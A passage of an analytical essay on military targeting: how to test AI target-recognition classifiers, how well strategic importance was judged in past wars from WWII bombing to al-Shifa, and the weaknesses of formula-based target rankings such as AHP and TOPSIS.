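If the 90th score is 0.30, the software will from then on list every label that scores at least 0.30. A picture with 0.48 for "transporter", 0.37 for "crane truck" and 0.15 for "farm lorry" gets the set "transporter or crane truck". The software can send an analyst every picture that gets more than one label or none.

The method relies on an assumption called exchangeability. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with their scores, and 90 of those places are at or above the cut-off.

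Distribution shift breaks that assumption. In snow, perhaps only 45% of correct labels would score 0.30 or more, so the sets would contain the right label 45% of the time while the display still showed 90%.

The 90% is also an average over all pictures. If a tenth of them show snow, the sets could be right 45% of the time in snow and 95% of the time elsewhere, and the average would still be 90%. Testers can calculate a separate cut-off for snow, but they need snowy pictures with known answers. The 90% also doesn't apply specifically to the pictures that get only the label "transporter", which are the ones most likely to become nominations. The precision for those pictures still depends on the base rate, and testers need to measure it separately.

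### A test plan

Testing starts with a written statement of the intended use that is more specific than "finds targets," which can't be tested. A testable statement would be "marks possible missile transporters in daylight satellite pictures of the eastern province, from April to October, for an analyst to examine." This also makes clear that nobody has claimed the software works in January. According to an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, narrow uses also let operators keep a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and check the software against it.

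The tester then lists the conditions within that use. Two sensors, three angles, three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and two seasons make 144 combinations. At 300 pictures each, a full test would need 43,200 pictures with known answers, which few forces could collect. The tester should focus on the combinations that the force expects to meet most often and those where mistakes would do the most harm. If the tester can't cover a combination, the statement of use should exclude it.

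Every important condition needs its own sample and its own result. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Pictures | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, desert | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Clear, forest | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Snow | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 88%, while a unit in a snowy province would get 30%. Because the snow test used only 50 pictures, the true figure for snow could be between about 18% and 45%, but even 45% is far below the other two figures.

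Someone other than the developer should collect and keep the test pictures, which have to come from different vehicles, places and days than the training pictures. ATRNet-STAR's ordinary test splits its pictures at random. This can put almost the same picture in both the training and test sets, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, as Shaya notes. Developers may see the results for each condition, but not the pictures. They can still gradually tune the software to the test if they take it often enough, so the tester has to keep replacing part of it.

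The labels used as known answers in testing also need checking. Manson found that Maven's first labellers were military volunteers who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures. The agency that runs part of the project now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Hiding the classifier's scores from labellers and having two people judge each picture independently, as suggested for checking Lavender, would help here.

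The test set should contain many civilian objects that look like the target, such as crane trucks, fuel tankers and long farm trailers. Some look-alikes should be in walled yards and some transporters on ordinary streets, to separate each vehicle from its usual surroundings. The tester can also blank out the vehicles, as Shaya did. If the software still reports a transporter, it is responding to the surroundings.

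The tester measures abstention by reporting how many pictures the software answered and how many of those answers were right. Suppose it abstains on 300 of 1,000 pictures and gets 665 of the other 700 right. It is 95% accurate when it answers, but analysts must examine the remaining 300 pictures, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. The tester needs the same counts for each condition. If the software answers 90 of 100 snowy pictures and gets only 30 right, it isn't abstaining when it should.

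After that, the tester follows some cases through every step from the raw picture to the line on the approval screen. Another program may compress the picture before the classifier receives it, shift the coordinates, or turn "unknown" into a blank field. A correct label could lose its date or its warning at any of Maven's many data connections. How the reviewer responds to the screen needs a separate test.

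Every update requires a new test, because retraining on snow may make the classifier worse in the desert. During the first weeks in Ukraine, suppliers retrained algorithms overnight, according to Bateman and Manson, and nobody could repeat a full test that fast. A practical compromise is to run a short fixed test for each condition, which takes an hour, and to use the classifier only in the conditions where it passes until the full test is complete. A new sensor or a change in how the software prepares images also counts as an update, even if the classifier itself is unchanged.

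Once the system is in use, staff can watch for shift without knowing the right answers. They should investigate if abstentions rise suddenly or the system reports twice the usual number of transporters in a week. To measure accuracy, analysts need to check a random sample of recent cases against other evidence, including cases the software didn't flag. Suppose they check 100 a week and suspend the system if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, they will suspend it needlessly in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate has risen to 15%, they will suspend it in the first week about 94% of the time. The force should set this limit before deployment, before anyone depends on the system.

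### Who checks that this happens

US acquisition rules only partly require such a plan. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical programs, one AI and one conventional software, through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They checked whether the rules gave clear instructions wherever staff must write a document or make a decision.

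The pathway covered frequent releases and general cybersecurity well, but its instructions were weak or missing on governing training data, tracing each model version to the data it came from, deciding when to retrain, and managing a decline in performance. Other Pentagon documents cover some of this, including AI testing guidance from 2024, but a program office has to find them and decide how they apply. The study examined only written rules, so it can't show how often real programs skip these steps. Some offices probably do more than the pathway requires, but according to the study, that depends on the office.

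Public benchmarks can't supply the missing test data. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) still treated MSTAR as the standard while listing its weaknesses, and MSTAR's much larger successor contains only civilian vehicles. Real examples are scarce because, as Defense One points out, Russian or Chinese missiles are far harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians. Armed forces may hold better test sets in secret, but outsiders can't use them to check a supplier's claim.

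That leaves official testers, whose numbers have fallen. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of major systems, and the military services have their own test teams. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. He said a review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require. The office had 82 civilians at the time, so this was a 63% cut in civilian staff. The cut is 76% if measured from the 126 civilian posts the office was authorised to fill, the baseline used by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

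*Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports the GAO's findings. The office had 45 positions by September 2025, and the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the remaining staff said they were each covering more programs, often outside their expertise. The GAO warned of a higher risk that systems will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not report a confirmed case of this.

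*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports on another GAO review, which found that a separate Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan, 29 were incomplete in April. The council through which military organisations share such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of these organisations told the GAO that they had problems during that time that closer collaboration could have eased.

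Outsiders can also see less of what the testers find. By August 2026 the testing office had taken its reports off the public internet, including annual reports that the law requires it to publish (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of US weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable for a classifier, since a table of accuracy by weather and terrain would show an enemy which conditions make it fail. The office could leave that table out of a public report and still state who ran the test, how many of the expected conditions it covered and whether the system passed.

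## How well strategic importance has been judged in past wars

A target's strategic importance is the difference between what the enemy can do if it loses the target, after it has adapted, and what it can do if it keeps the target. Only one of these futures happens, and the other is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both, so nobody can check a judgment of importance the way a tester checks a classifier's label, by finding out what was at the site.

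In an invented example, Carrow Works makes 500 of the 1,000 fuses that an enemy produces each month, and would take three months to repair after an attack. If the enemy's army uses 600 fuses a month and has 1,500 in store, the other factories still supply 500, so the army takes 100 a month from its stores and doesn't run short. If the army instead uses 900 a month and has 400 in store, the stores last one month, and the army is 800 fuses short over the next two.

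Carrow Works makes half the fuses in both cases and looks the same from above. The two cases differ in the size of the fuse stockpile and the rate of use, which satellites can rarely measure. Satellite images also can't show a plan to move the machines to another town, or an engineer's discovery that an older fuse will work. Analysts have to estimate all this, and enough records survive from a few wars to show how well they did.

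### The questions asked in 1942

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, asked for a study of how quickly bombing would weaken Germany and when an invasion would become possible. The Committee of Operations Analysts, which took on the study, brought together officers, government economists, and civilians from finance and academia. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the committee had no specialist in industrial engineering or management.

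For each industry, the committee sensibly asked what minimum the enemy needed, what stocks and substitutes existed, how fast each plant could recover, and how long a loss would take to affect the front. The enemy's minimum needs were especially hard to establish. When air intelligence staff asked American railway experts how much capacity their own country could spare, the experts replied that any reduction would be serious. Further study suggested that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harming the war effort. If experts could misjudge their own country's railways by that much, estimates for Germany were bound to be rough.

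In March 1943 the committee reported on 19 industries. It declined to give an invasion date because it could not predict the bomber force's size or accuracy. It listed the industries, evidently in order of preference, with aircraft first, ball bearings second and oil third.

### Ball bearings

The committee was right that about half of Germany's bearings came from plants at Schweinfurt and that German war production could not do without them. It also believed that stockpiling bearings was impractical and that Germany had not done it, and it expected the effects of an attack to begin within about a month.

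The Economic Objectives Unit, a group of American analysts in London, expected a longer delay. *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, Rostow's insider account of the unit, gives its reasoning. Germany had about 2,000 fighters at the front and lost 650 a month, so without replacements the force would last about three months. It had 10,000 tanks and lost 1,000 a month, so they would last ten months. The unit added several months for bearings and parts already in store or in production. It estimated that, once bearing production ended, it would take at least five months to halve the fighter force and nine months to halve the tank force.

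American bombers attacked the bearing plants at Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and in September the plants produced 35% of their earlier output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official postwar inquiry that seized German records and questioned German officials, found that the bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machines inside. The Germans gave one man broad powers to requisition labour and materials, dispersed the industry, redesigned equipment to use other bearings, and drew on substantial stocks. By the autumn of 1944 production had returned to its earlier level, and the inquiry found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production.

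The inquiry's finding is strong evidence against the committee's forecast, but weaker evidence that bearings were unimportant. The forecast had assumed that the plants would stay out of action, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the second raid, on 14 October, and did not return for four months. The raids therefore tested only an interrupted attack on an enemy with time to recover.

The attack on aircraft factories went wrong in a similar way, yet the air forces achieved their aim. In the last week of February 1944 the bombers dropped 3,636 tons on aircraft plants. The German air force still accepted more new aircraft in March than in January, and 39,807 over the year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The attackers had not allowed for the factories' spare capacity, particularly for airframes. But long-range American fighters now escorted the bombers and had orders to seek combat, and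 Germany lost experienced pilots faster than it could train replacements. By spring its air force was no longer an effective opponent. Judging the target list by that outcome would have credited the factory raids with much of what the escorts achieved.

### Oil, where the analysts were largely right

Assessments of Germany's oil supply are the best evidence that analysts can identify a critical system. The committee called Germany's oil position extremely tight, and estimated that stocks and substitutes would delay the full effect of losing the main synthetic plants by no more than four months. In February 1944 the Economic Objectives Unit wrote that no other target system held such promise for hastening Germany's defeat.

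Bombers made two preliminary attacks that May, and the main ones followed after the Normandy landings in June. The synthetic plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September, and their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany used up its stocks in about six months, so the committee's estimate of four months was fair. Pilots trained less for lack of fuel, and in early 1945 the Russians overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, described the losses as terrible in a letter to Hitler in June 1944. That letter is better evidence than anything he told interrogators after the war, because he had no reason to please the Allies when he wrote it.

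Even after a target system was identified, bombers had to attack it repeatedly. The Leuna oil plant, the largest of its kind, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack and two days after a later one. Holding its output to an average of 9% of capacity took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, compared with about 12,000 tons for the whole bearing industry. Oil plants were also harder to disperse than bearing factories, and a much larger force was available in 1944. Both differences affected the results, and the records aren't enough to separate their effects.

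The analysts also missed some of oil's importance because they did not fully understand how German synthetic oil, nitrogen and rubber plants depended on one another. When the oil plants stopped, monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000, and the Germans began to fill shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls this a fortuitous by-product. Rating each plant separately would also have missed this effect.

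Earlier failures had made it harder to argue for bombing oil, because people took the results of weak attacks as evidence about the target. British raids on oil in 1940 and 1941 achieved little, as did an American raid, with heavy losses, on the Romanian refineries in August 1943. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, called the advocates of bombing oil the "oily boys". Rostow recalls that by 1944 it was considered sophisticated to believe Germany's oil position was sound.

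### Four rankings in eight months

Allied planners ranked German industries several times between September 1942 and the spring of 1943. The first column below comes from *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, part of an American plan. The second is the list that Allied leaders agreed on at Casablanca. The last comes from *CBO Trident*, the plan for the combined British and American offensive.

| System | September 1942 | Casablanca, January 1943 | Committee, March 1943 | Combined plan, spring 1943 |
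|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft industry | 1–3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Submarine yards | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Transport network | 5 | 3 | 9 | not listed |
| Electric power | 6 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Oil | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ball bearings | not listed | not listed | 2 | 3 |

The rankings changed more in eight months than the German economy did. Some of the changes came from better information, and some from mixing importance with other considerations. For example, the first list gives a suggested order of attack, and submarines probably returned to the top because Allied shipping losses were reaching a crisis. The aircraft industry stayed near the top throughout and oil was always on the list, so the membership of the leading group changed less than the order within it.

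The right ranking of targets also depended on how soon results were needed. In March 1944 General Eisenhower had to choose between attacking oil and attacking French railways before the invasion of Normandy. He chose railways, because nobody could guarantee that attacks on oil would weaken German forces in the west within 30 days of the landing. The Economic Objectives Unit had conceded much the same in its own draft. Rostow still thinks this was a false choice, since bombing bridges would have needed fewer bombers than bombing rail yards and left some for oil. He is defending his own side of the dispute, however, and the official history regards the bombing of transport, which the committee had ranked ninth, as decisive in the end.

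### Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991

The wartime lists included most of the large German plants, but in Iraq planners did not know about most of the sites they wanted to destroy. When the air campaign began in January 1991, their list had two nuclear targets. A week later President George H. W. Bush said the attacks had put Saddam Hussein out of the business of building nuclear bombs for a long time.

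By the end of the war, the list of nuclear targets in Iraq had grown to eight, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force. UN inspectors then found more than 20 sites, 16 of which the study describes as main facilities. Iraq had also moved equipment and material to protect them from the bombing. The study concluded that the bombing had done little more than inconvenience the programme. The inspectors later dismantled much of what was left.

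Damage reports did not show that intelligence agencies had failed to find some weapons sites. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), assessments indicated that the bombing had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites (76%) that planners had classed as nuclear, biological or chemical. By 1996, however, the CIA counted 34 sites with suspected links to the chemical programme alone, and UN inspectors had made chemical inspections at more than 60 places, not all of which were weapons sites.

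A count of destroyed sites on a list doesn't show which targets the list left out, just as a classifier's precision doesn't show what it missed. Unknown sites also make importance harder to judge. If two laboratories do the same work, analysts who know of only one will rate it as irreplaceable. *Surveying Gulf War Airpower* (1993), an article on the Air Force study, treats incomplete knowledge of the targets as a problem for every wartime assessment, even in a short war with many sensors.

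### The al-Shifa factory in 1998

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier. The CIA had a soil sample from near the factory that reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. US officials also believed that Osama bin Laden had a financial link to the plant, and they expected the strike to prevent him from getting a chemical weapon.

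The factory made medicines, which some officials at first denied. After the strike, the United States froze the assets of its owner, a Saudi businessman, and released them the next year, when he sued. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that President Clinton and his senior advisers still defended their judgement because of the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

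The claim that the factory mattered depended on four others: the sample contained EMPTA, the EMPTA came from the factory, the factory was making or storing it for al-Qaeda, and al-Qaeda had no ready alternative. If each of these had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%, so an official who was fairly confident of each one could still probably be wrong about the factory.

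The harm is just as hard to measure. Werner Daum, a former German ambassador to Sudan, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people died because the country lost the factory's medicines, but he gave no count. Checking his guess would require knowing what Sudan could import instead and how many patients went without. This is the same calculation as for Carrow Works, with medicines in place of fuses.

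### Killing the leaders of armed groups

When the target is a person, their importance depends on who takes over. Researchers call killing or capturing a leader "decapitation", and they disagree about whether it works.

*When Heads Roll* (Jenna Jordan, 2009) examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 and found that losing a leader did not make a group more likely to collapse than groups ordinarily are over time. Groups that kept their leaders fell apart more often, and large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Bryan Price, 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost a leader were more likely to end. The effect was strongest in a group's early years and might disappear after about 20 years. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Patrick Johnston, 2012) compared successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders, covering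 118 attempts in 90 campaigns. After successful attempts, campaigns ended sooner, governments won more often and insurgent attacks were more likely to fall.

Part of the disagreement may come from which groups governments choose to target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 large groups and 100 small ones, and that losing a leader raises the chance of collapse from 20% to 30% for large groups and from 80% to 90% for small ones. Governments worry more about large groups, so they remove the leaders of 80 large groups and 20 small ones.

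| | Groups that lost a leader | Collapsed | Groups that kept theirs | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Small | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 100 | 68 |

Losing a leader made every kind of group more likely to collapse, yet 42% of groups that lost a leader collapsed, compared with 68% of groups that did not. A raw comparison like Jordan's can therefore make decapitation look useless or harmful even when it works.

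Johnston's design deals with much of this, because he compared successful attacks on leaders with failed ones, so a government had chosen to attack in every case. If luck decided which attempts succeeded, the failed attempts would show roughly what would have happened had the successful ones failed. But a government with good informers is more likely both to find a leader and to win the war, and the sample leaves out failed attempts that nobody reported. Price's method takes account of a group's age, but a government often takes other action against a group in the years after its leader dies, and that action may be what ends the group.

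The studies also measure different outcomes. A government can win a campaign while the group survives, and a group can dissolve while its members keep fighting under another name. Still, Jordan and Price agree that age matters, so the evidence supports a rough distinction between young groups that depend on one person and old ones that can replace their leaders. It is little help in judging any particular leader, and even less help in judging the junior members who reportedly filled most of Lavender's list, because the studies concern people at or near the top.

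### Why experience teaches so little

Damage is easier to see than its effect. The roofless factories at Schweinfurt looked ruined, but most of the machine tools inside still worked. Even damage can be hard to judge in combat. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports that pilots in the 1991 Gulf War said they sometimes couldn't tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it was already destroyed.

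When effects are hard to see, armed forces tend to count what they can. In Vietnam, the United States used enemy dead as a measure of progress. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts that units inflated their figures to please superiors and that the total was a poor guide to the enemy's determination to continue. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. US officials' figure of 13,000 targets struck in Iran is also a count of actions, and would be the same whether or not the targets mattered.

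If a target is never attacked, its predicted importance can't be compared with the effect of an attack. The Allies never systematically bombed German electric power, partly because the committee thought that hardly any industry relied on a single power station, since a network pooled most of the electricity within each area. German officials later said they had feared such an attack, and the Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that any loss of power would have directly affected war production. That may well be right, but analysts had been just as sure about ball bearings before the raids on them, and how the Germans would have coped with losing power was never tested.

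Even a thorough inquiry can't always separate causes. By late 1944 the Allies were bombing cities, railways and oil plants while their armies advanced, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey admitted it could not isolate the effect of the later city raids on production. The Survey's authority is also disputed. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that some think the Survey has distorted opinion about air power, and that its leaders were financiers and professors chosen because they knew nothing about the subject. That made them less likely to defend an air force's record, but it may also have made them less able to judge it.

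These gaps also affect targeting software. A program trained on old target lists learns to predict which targets planners chose. Training it to identify the targets that mattered would require records of what the loss of each target changed, and hardly any exist.

### What vague intelligence can support

Rostow says that his unit's data yielded only orders of magnitude, which was enough to compare aircraft with submarines. Fighters turned over in three months and submarines in 50 months, so an error of a month or two did not change the conclusion that cutting production would affect fighters much sooner.

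Uncertain estimates do make a difference when targets are closer in importance. Suppose analysts know only that the enemy has between 400 and 3,000 fuses in store and uses between 600 and 900 a month. If Carrow Works stopped for good, the shortage could begin after one month or after 30. If losing a second factory would cause a shortage after two to 12 months, the evidence does not support ranking either factory above the other, even if a program lists them fourth and fifth. The analysts could still confidently rank both above a depot that the enemy can replace in two days.

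An assessment could therefore sort targets into a few classes, such as "likely to matter before the operation ends", "unlikely to matter by then" and "cannot tell". The last class is necessary because without it a program will rank unknown sites in the middle, as if they were moderately important. A finer ranking is justified when analysts have good figures for stocks, use and repair, as they nearly did for German oil by 1944. Reviewers should ask to see those figures before accepting a finer ranking.

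A conditional claim is often more useful than a rank. For Carrow Works, the claim might be that if the army uses 900 fuses a month and has fewer than 1,200 in store, closing the works for three months will leave the army short. A reviewer can see what the claim depends on and ask whether anyone has evidence about the stores. If the analyst also records when the shortage should appear and what would be visible at the front, someone can later check whether it happened.

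## Ranking targets by formula and by language model

Analysts can often sort targets only into a few broad classes of importance, but planners want a numbered list. A formula can produce one by turning people's judgements into scores. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can also produce one. Both methods lack information about how an enemy would adapt to a loss, and a numbered list can hide that gap.

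### Weighted scores

Suppose analysts score three sites from 0 to 10 on three criteria. "Effect" is how much the enemy's operations would suffer, "replacement" is how hard the site would be to replace, and "timing" is how soon the enemy would feel the loss. The software multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, site A gets 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 6.2.

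| Site | Effect | Replacement | Timing | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The same sites rank A, C, B with one set of weights and B, C, A with the other. Two competent planners could easily differ by a tenth in the weight they give to effect.

The scores are uncertain too. If each score could be off by up to one point, so could each total. With the first set of weights, A's total is only 0.3 points above B's, but A's true total could be anywhere from 5.2 to 7.2 and B's from 4.9 to 6.9.

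The weights determine how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. With the first set, one extra point for effect makes up for losing two and a half points for timing. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a point means. A timing score of 10 might mean that the enemy feels the loss within a day, or within a month. If staff redefine the scale, they have to choose the weights again.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

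People find it hard to assign a criterion a weight such as 0.3 directly. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, they instead compare two criteria at a time. They rate each pair on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is vastly more important than the other).

Suppose a planner rates effect at 2 against replacement and 3 against timing, and replacement at 2 against timing. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so timing gets 1/3 against effect. For each criterion, the software multiplies the three ratings, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, and takes the cube root:

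effect: ∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82

replacement: ∛(½ × 1 × 2) = 1.00

timing: ∛(⅓ × ½ × 1) = 0.55

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and A ranks first. If the planner changes only one answer, by one step on the nine-point scale, to rate effect and replacement as equal, the weights become 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17, and B ranks first.

AHP includes a check for contradictory answers. The planner rated effect twice as important as replacement, and replacement twice as important as timing. Effect should therefore be four times as important as timing, but the planner said three. Saaty's consistency ratio compares such discrepancies with those in random answers, and users normally accept a ratio below 0.1. This planner's ratio is about 0.01, but the check doesn't test whether the answers are right, so a planner who was consistently wrong about what matters would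 also pass.

### Distance from an ideal site

TOPSIS, short for "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution", combines the scores differently. The software puts the criteria on a common scale and applies the weights. It then builds an imaginary best site from the highest value in each column, and an imaginary worst site from the lowest values. It measures how far each real site is from both, and calculates

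closeness = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from best)

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, TOPSIS gives A 0.54, B 0.45 and C 0.41. The weighted sum put C above B using the same criterion scores and weights. TOPSIS squares the gaps when it measures distance, so B's one large strength counts for more than C's several moderate ones. Either rule could be reasonable, but someone should choose between them deliberately and record the choice in the target file.

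### Degrees of membership for vague words

Some inputs are words, such as "heavy traffic at the depot". Fuzzy set theory lets something belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose staff decide that a day with 20 lorries or fewer has a membership of 0 in "heavy", that a day with 60 or more has a membership of 1, and that membership rises in a straight line between them. A day with 40 lorries then has a membership of 0.5.

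That 0.5 measures how well the word "heavy" describes a known count of 40 lorries, not the probability that traffic is heavy. The number also depends on the count at which staff define traffic as fully heavy. If they set that at 100 lorries, the membership of 40 falls to 0.25.

Analysts can also represent a rating as a range with a most typical value. Deng and Jiang (2017) do this for an invented territorial dispute in *D numbers theory based game-theoretic framework in adversarial decision making*. One of their criteria has an importance between 0.53 and 1.00, with 0.91 as the most typical value. They add the two ends of the range to four times the most typical value and divide by six, which gives 0.86. The later steps of the calculation don't use the width of the range.

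### How a new site can reorder the others

In many ranking methods, a site's score depends on the other sites on the list. Suppose the software divides each score by the highest score in its column, so that the best site on each criterion gets 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, site A scores 0.817 overall, C scores 0.800 and B scores 0.779.

Staff now add site D, which scores 10 for effect and 1 for each of the other criteria. This raises the highest effect score from 8 to 10, which lowers the other sites' results for effect, with A's falling the most.

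| Site | Before D | After D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.817 | 0.717 |
| B | 0.779 | 0.717 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| D | – | 0.571 |

D ranks last, but adding it moves C above A, an effect called rank reversal. TOPSIS and the usual form of AHP can also produce this reversal because both rescale scores against the current list.

A new option is sometimes a good reason to change the order, as defenders of these methods can point out. If D does the same work as A, the enemy can use one in place of the other, so losing A alone matters less. But the formula has no information about what D does, so it would have demoted A just as much if D had been unrelated to it.

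Rank reversal also lets an error in one site's record affect the ranking of others. If D's record is out of date and the site is now a school, the error endangers the school and also changes the order of three correctly described sites. Scoring each site against fixed definitions, without rescaling, avoids this. A tester can check for rank reversal by removing each site in turn and seeing whether the others change order.

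### What the published systems were tested against

Several papers apply these methods to simulated combat. Most rank threats, such as approaching aircraft or tanks, by how urgently a defender should respond. This is easier than ranking targets by strategic importance, because there is a definite answer to whether an attack came.

*A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) ranks nine kinds of air threat on six criteria, using fuzzy rules, AHP and TOPSIS. The tactical ballistic missile ranks first by a clear margin, with a closeness of 0.617. The next four threats lie between 0.397 and 0.406, so tiny changes in the inputs could reorder them. The fuzzy rules label a single fighter a high threat, but the final ranking puts it eighth of nine, below a category called "other" that the rules label a low threat.

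The weights are also hard to follow. The AHP weights printed for the six criteria add up to only 0.86, and they repeat the first six figures from a different table. The middle column below shows the weights recalculated from the printed comparisons. They differ widely from the weights in the TOPSIS calculation.

| Criterion | Weight implied by the comparisons | Weight used in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
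| Range | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Speed | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Altitude | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Lethality | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Intent | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Angle of attack | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The paper numbers the last three criteria differently in different tables, so a labelling slip may explain part of the mismatch, but not the figures for range and altitude. To validate the ranking, Sahni and Das compared it with the output of the fuzzy rules on other test data and found that it "performs satisfactorily", but they gave no figure. The rules came from "intuitive and expert considerations", so the comparison tests whether two versions of expert opinion agree.

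The fuzzy rules come from an earlier model in Das (2019), *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*. Das wrote a small set of the 1,215 possible rules and let the software interpolate the rest. In 500 simulated runs, the part of the program that handles radar jamming never pursued conflicting goals. This is a useful check of the software, but it doesn't test whether the threats were ranked correctly. Users found the reasoning logical when it was explained to them. The simulated attackers include A-10 aircraft flying at two and a half times the speed of sound, although real A-10s are subsonic. Das left tests on realistic scenarios, such as the 1991 air war against Iraq, for future work.

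*Method for making multi-attribute decisions in wargames* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) ranks ten simulated tanks. The scores run from 0.488 to 0.515, and the top two tanks differ by about 0.000009. Two of the six criteria have the same value for every tank, so they can't affect the order. The distance criterion appears to be reversed. Its formula correctly gives nearer tanks higher numbers, but a conversion step designed for raw distances then reverses the order, and the two farthest tanks get the highest distance threat. The overall score also penalises armour, which mixes how dangerous a tank is with how easy it is to destroy, and the four tanks without armour take the top four places.

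Sun and colleagues tested whether the ranking helped a program win a game. A program trained with extra rewards for hitting high-threat pieces won 78 of 100 games against a rule-following opponent, while one trained without the ranking won 62. The difference is probably not due to luck alone. But if the training used the same backwards distances as the worked example, the program improved despite them, so the extra wins are weak evidence that the ranking was right.

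Deng and Jiang call their result correct because a TOPSIS-based method predicts the same choice for each side from the same data. The two methods order some of the options differently. Both start from the same ten evaluators' opinions, so their agreement can't show that those opinions were right.

None of these four papers checked its ranking against real events. A tester could do so for air defence by replaying recorded raids and checking whether the program gave the highest ranks to the aircraft that went on to attack. Few such records exist for testing rankings of strategic importance.

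### What an honest ranking would show

The software can at least report how easily errors in the scores would change its ranking. For the three invented sites, suppose each of the nine scores is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, independently of the rest. A computer can check all 512 combinations in an instant. The table uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and splits ties equally.

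| Site | Total | Possible range | Comes first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 5.2–7.2 | 44% of combinations |
| C | 6.0 | 5.0–7.0 | 31% |
| B | 5.9 | 4.9–6.9 | 24% |

A is the site most likely to belong in first place, but the chance that it does is below 50%. The software should therefore show the three sites as tied. It could rank one site above another only when it comes out ahead in, say, 90% of combinations, and a commander should know who chose that threshold. A site that scored 9 on every criterion would stay above all three whatever the errors, so the formula supports ranking that site first.

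The display should also show which assumptions change the result. If timing keeps its weight of 0.2, A leads when the weight for effect is above about 0.46, and B leads when it is below. A commander can judge whether effect deserves that much weight much more easily than he or she can judge the difference between 6.2 and 5.9.

Some sites should be labelled "cannot be ranked". If nobody knows how hard A would be to replace, its replacement score could be anything from 0 to 10 and its total anything from 5.0 to 8.0. Software that fills the gap with an average score of 5 gives A a total of 6.5 and ranks it first, even though no evidence supports the 5.

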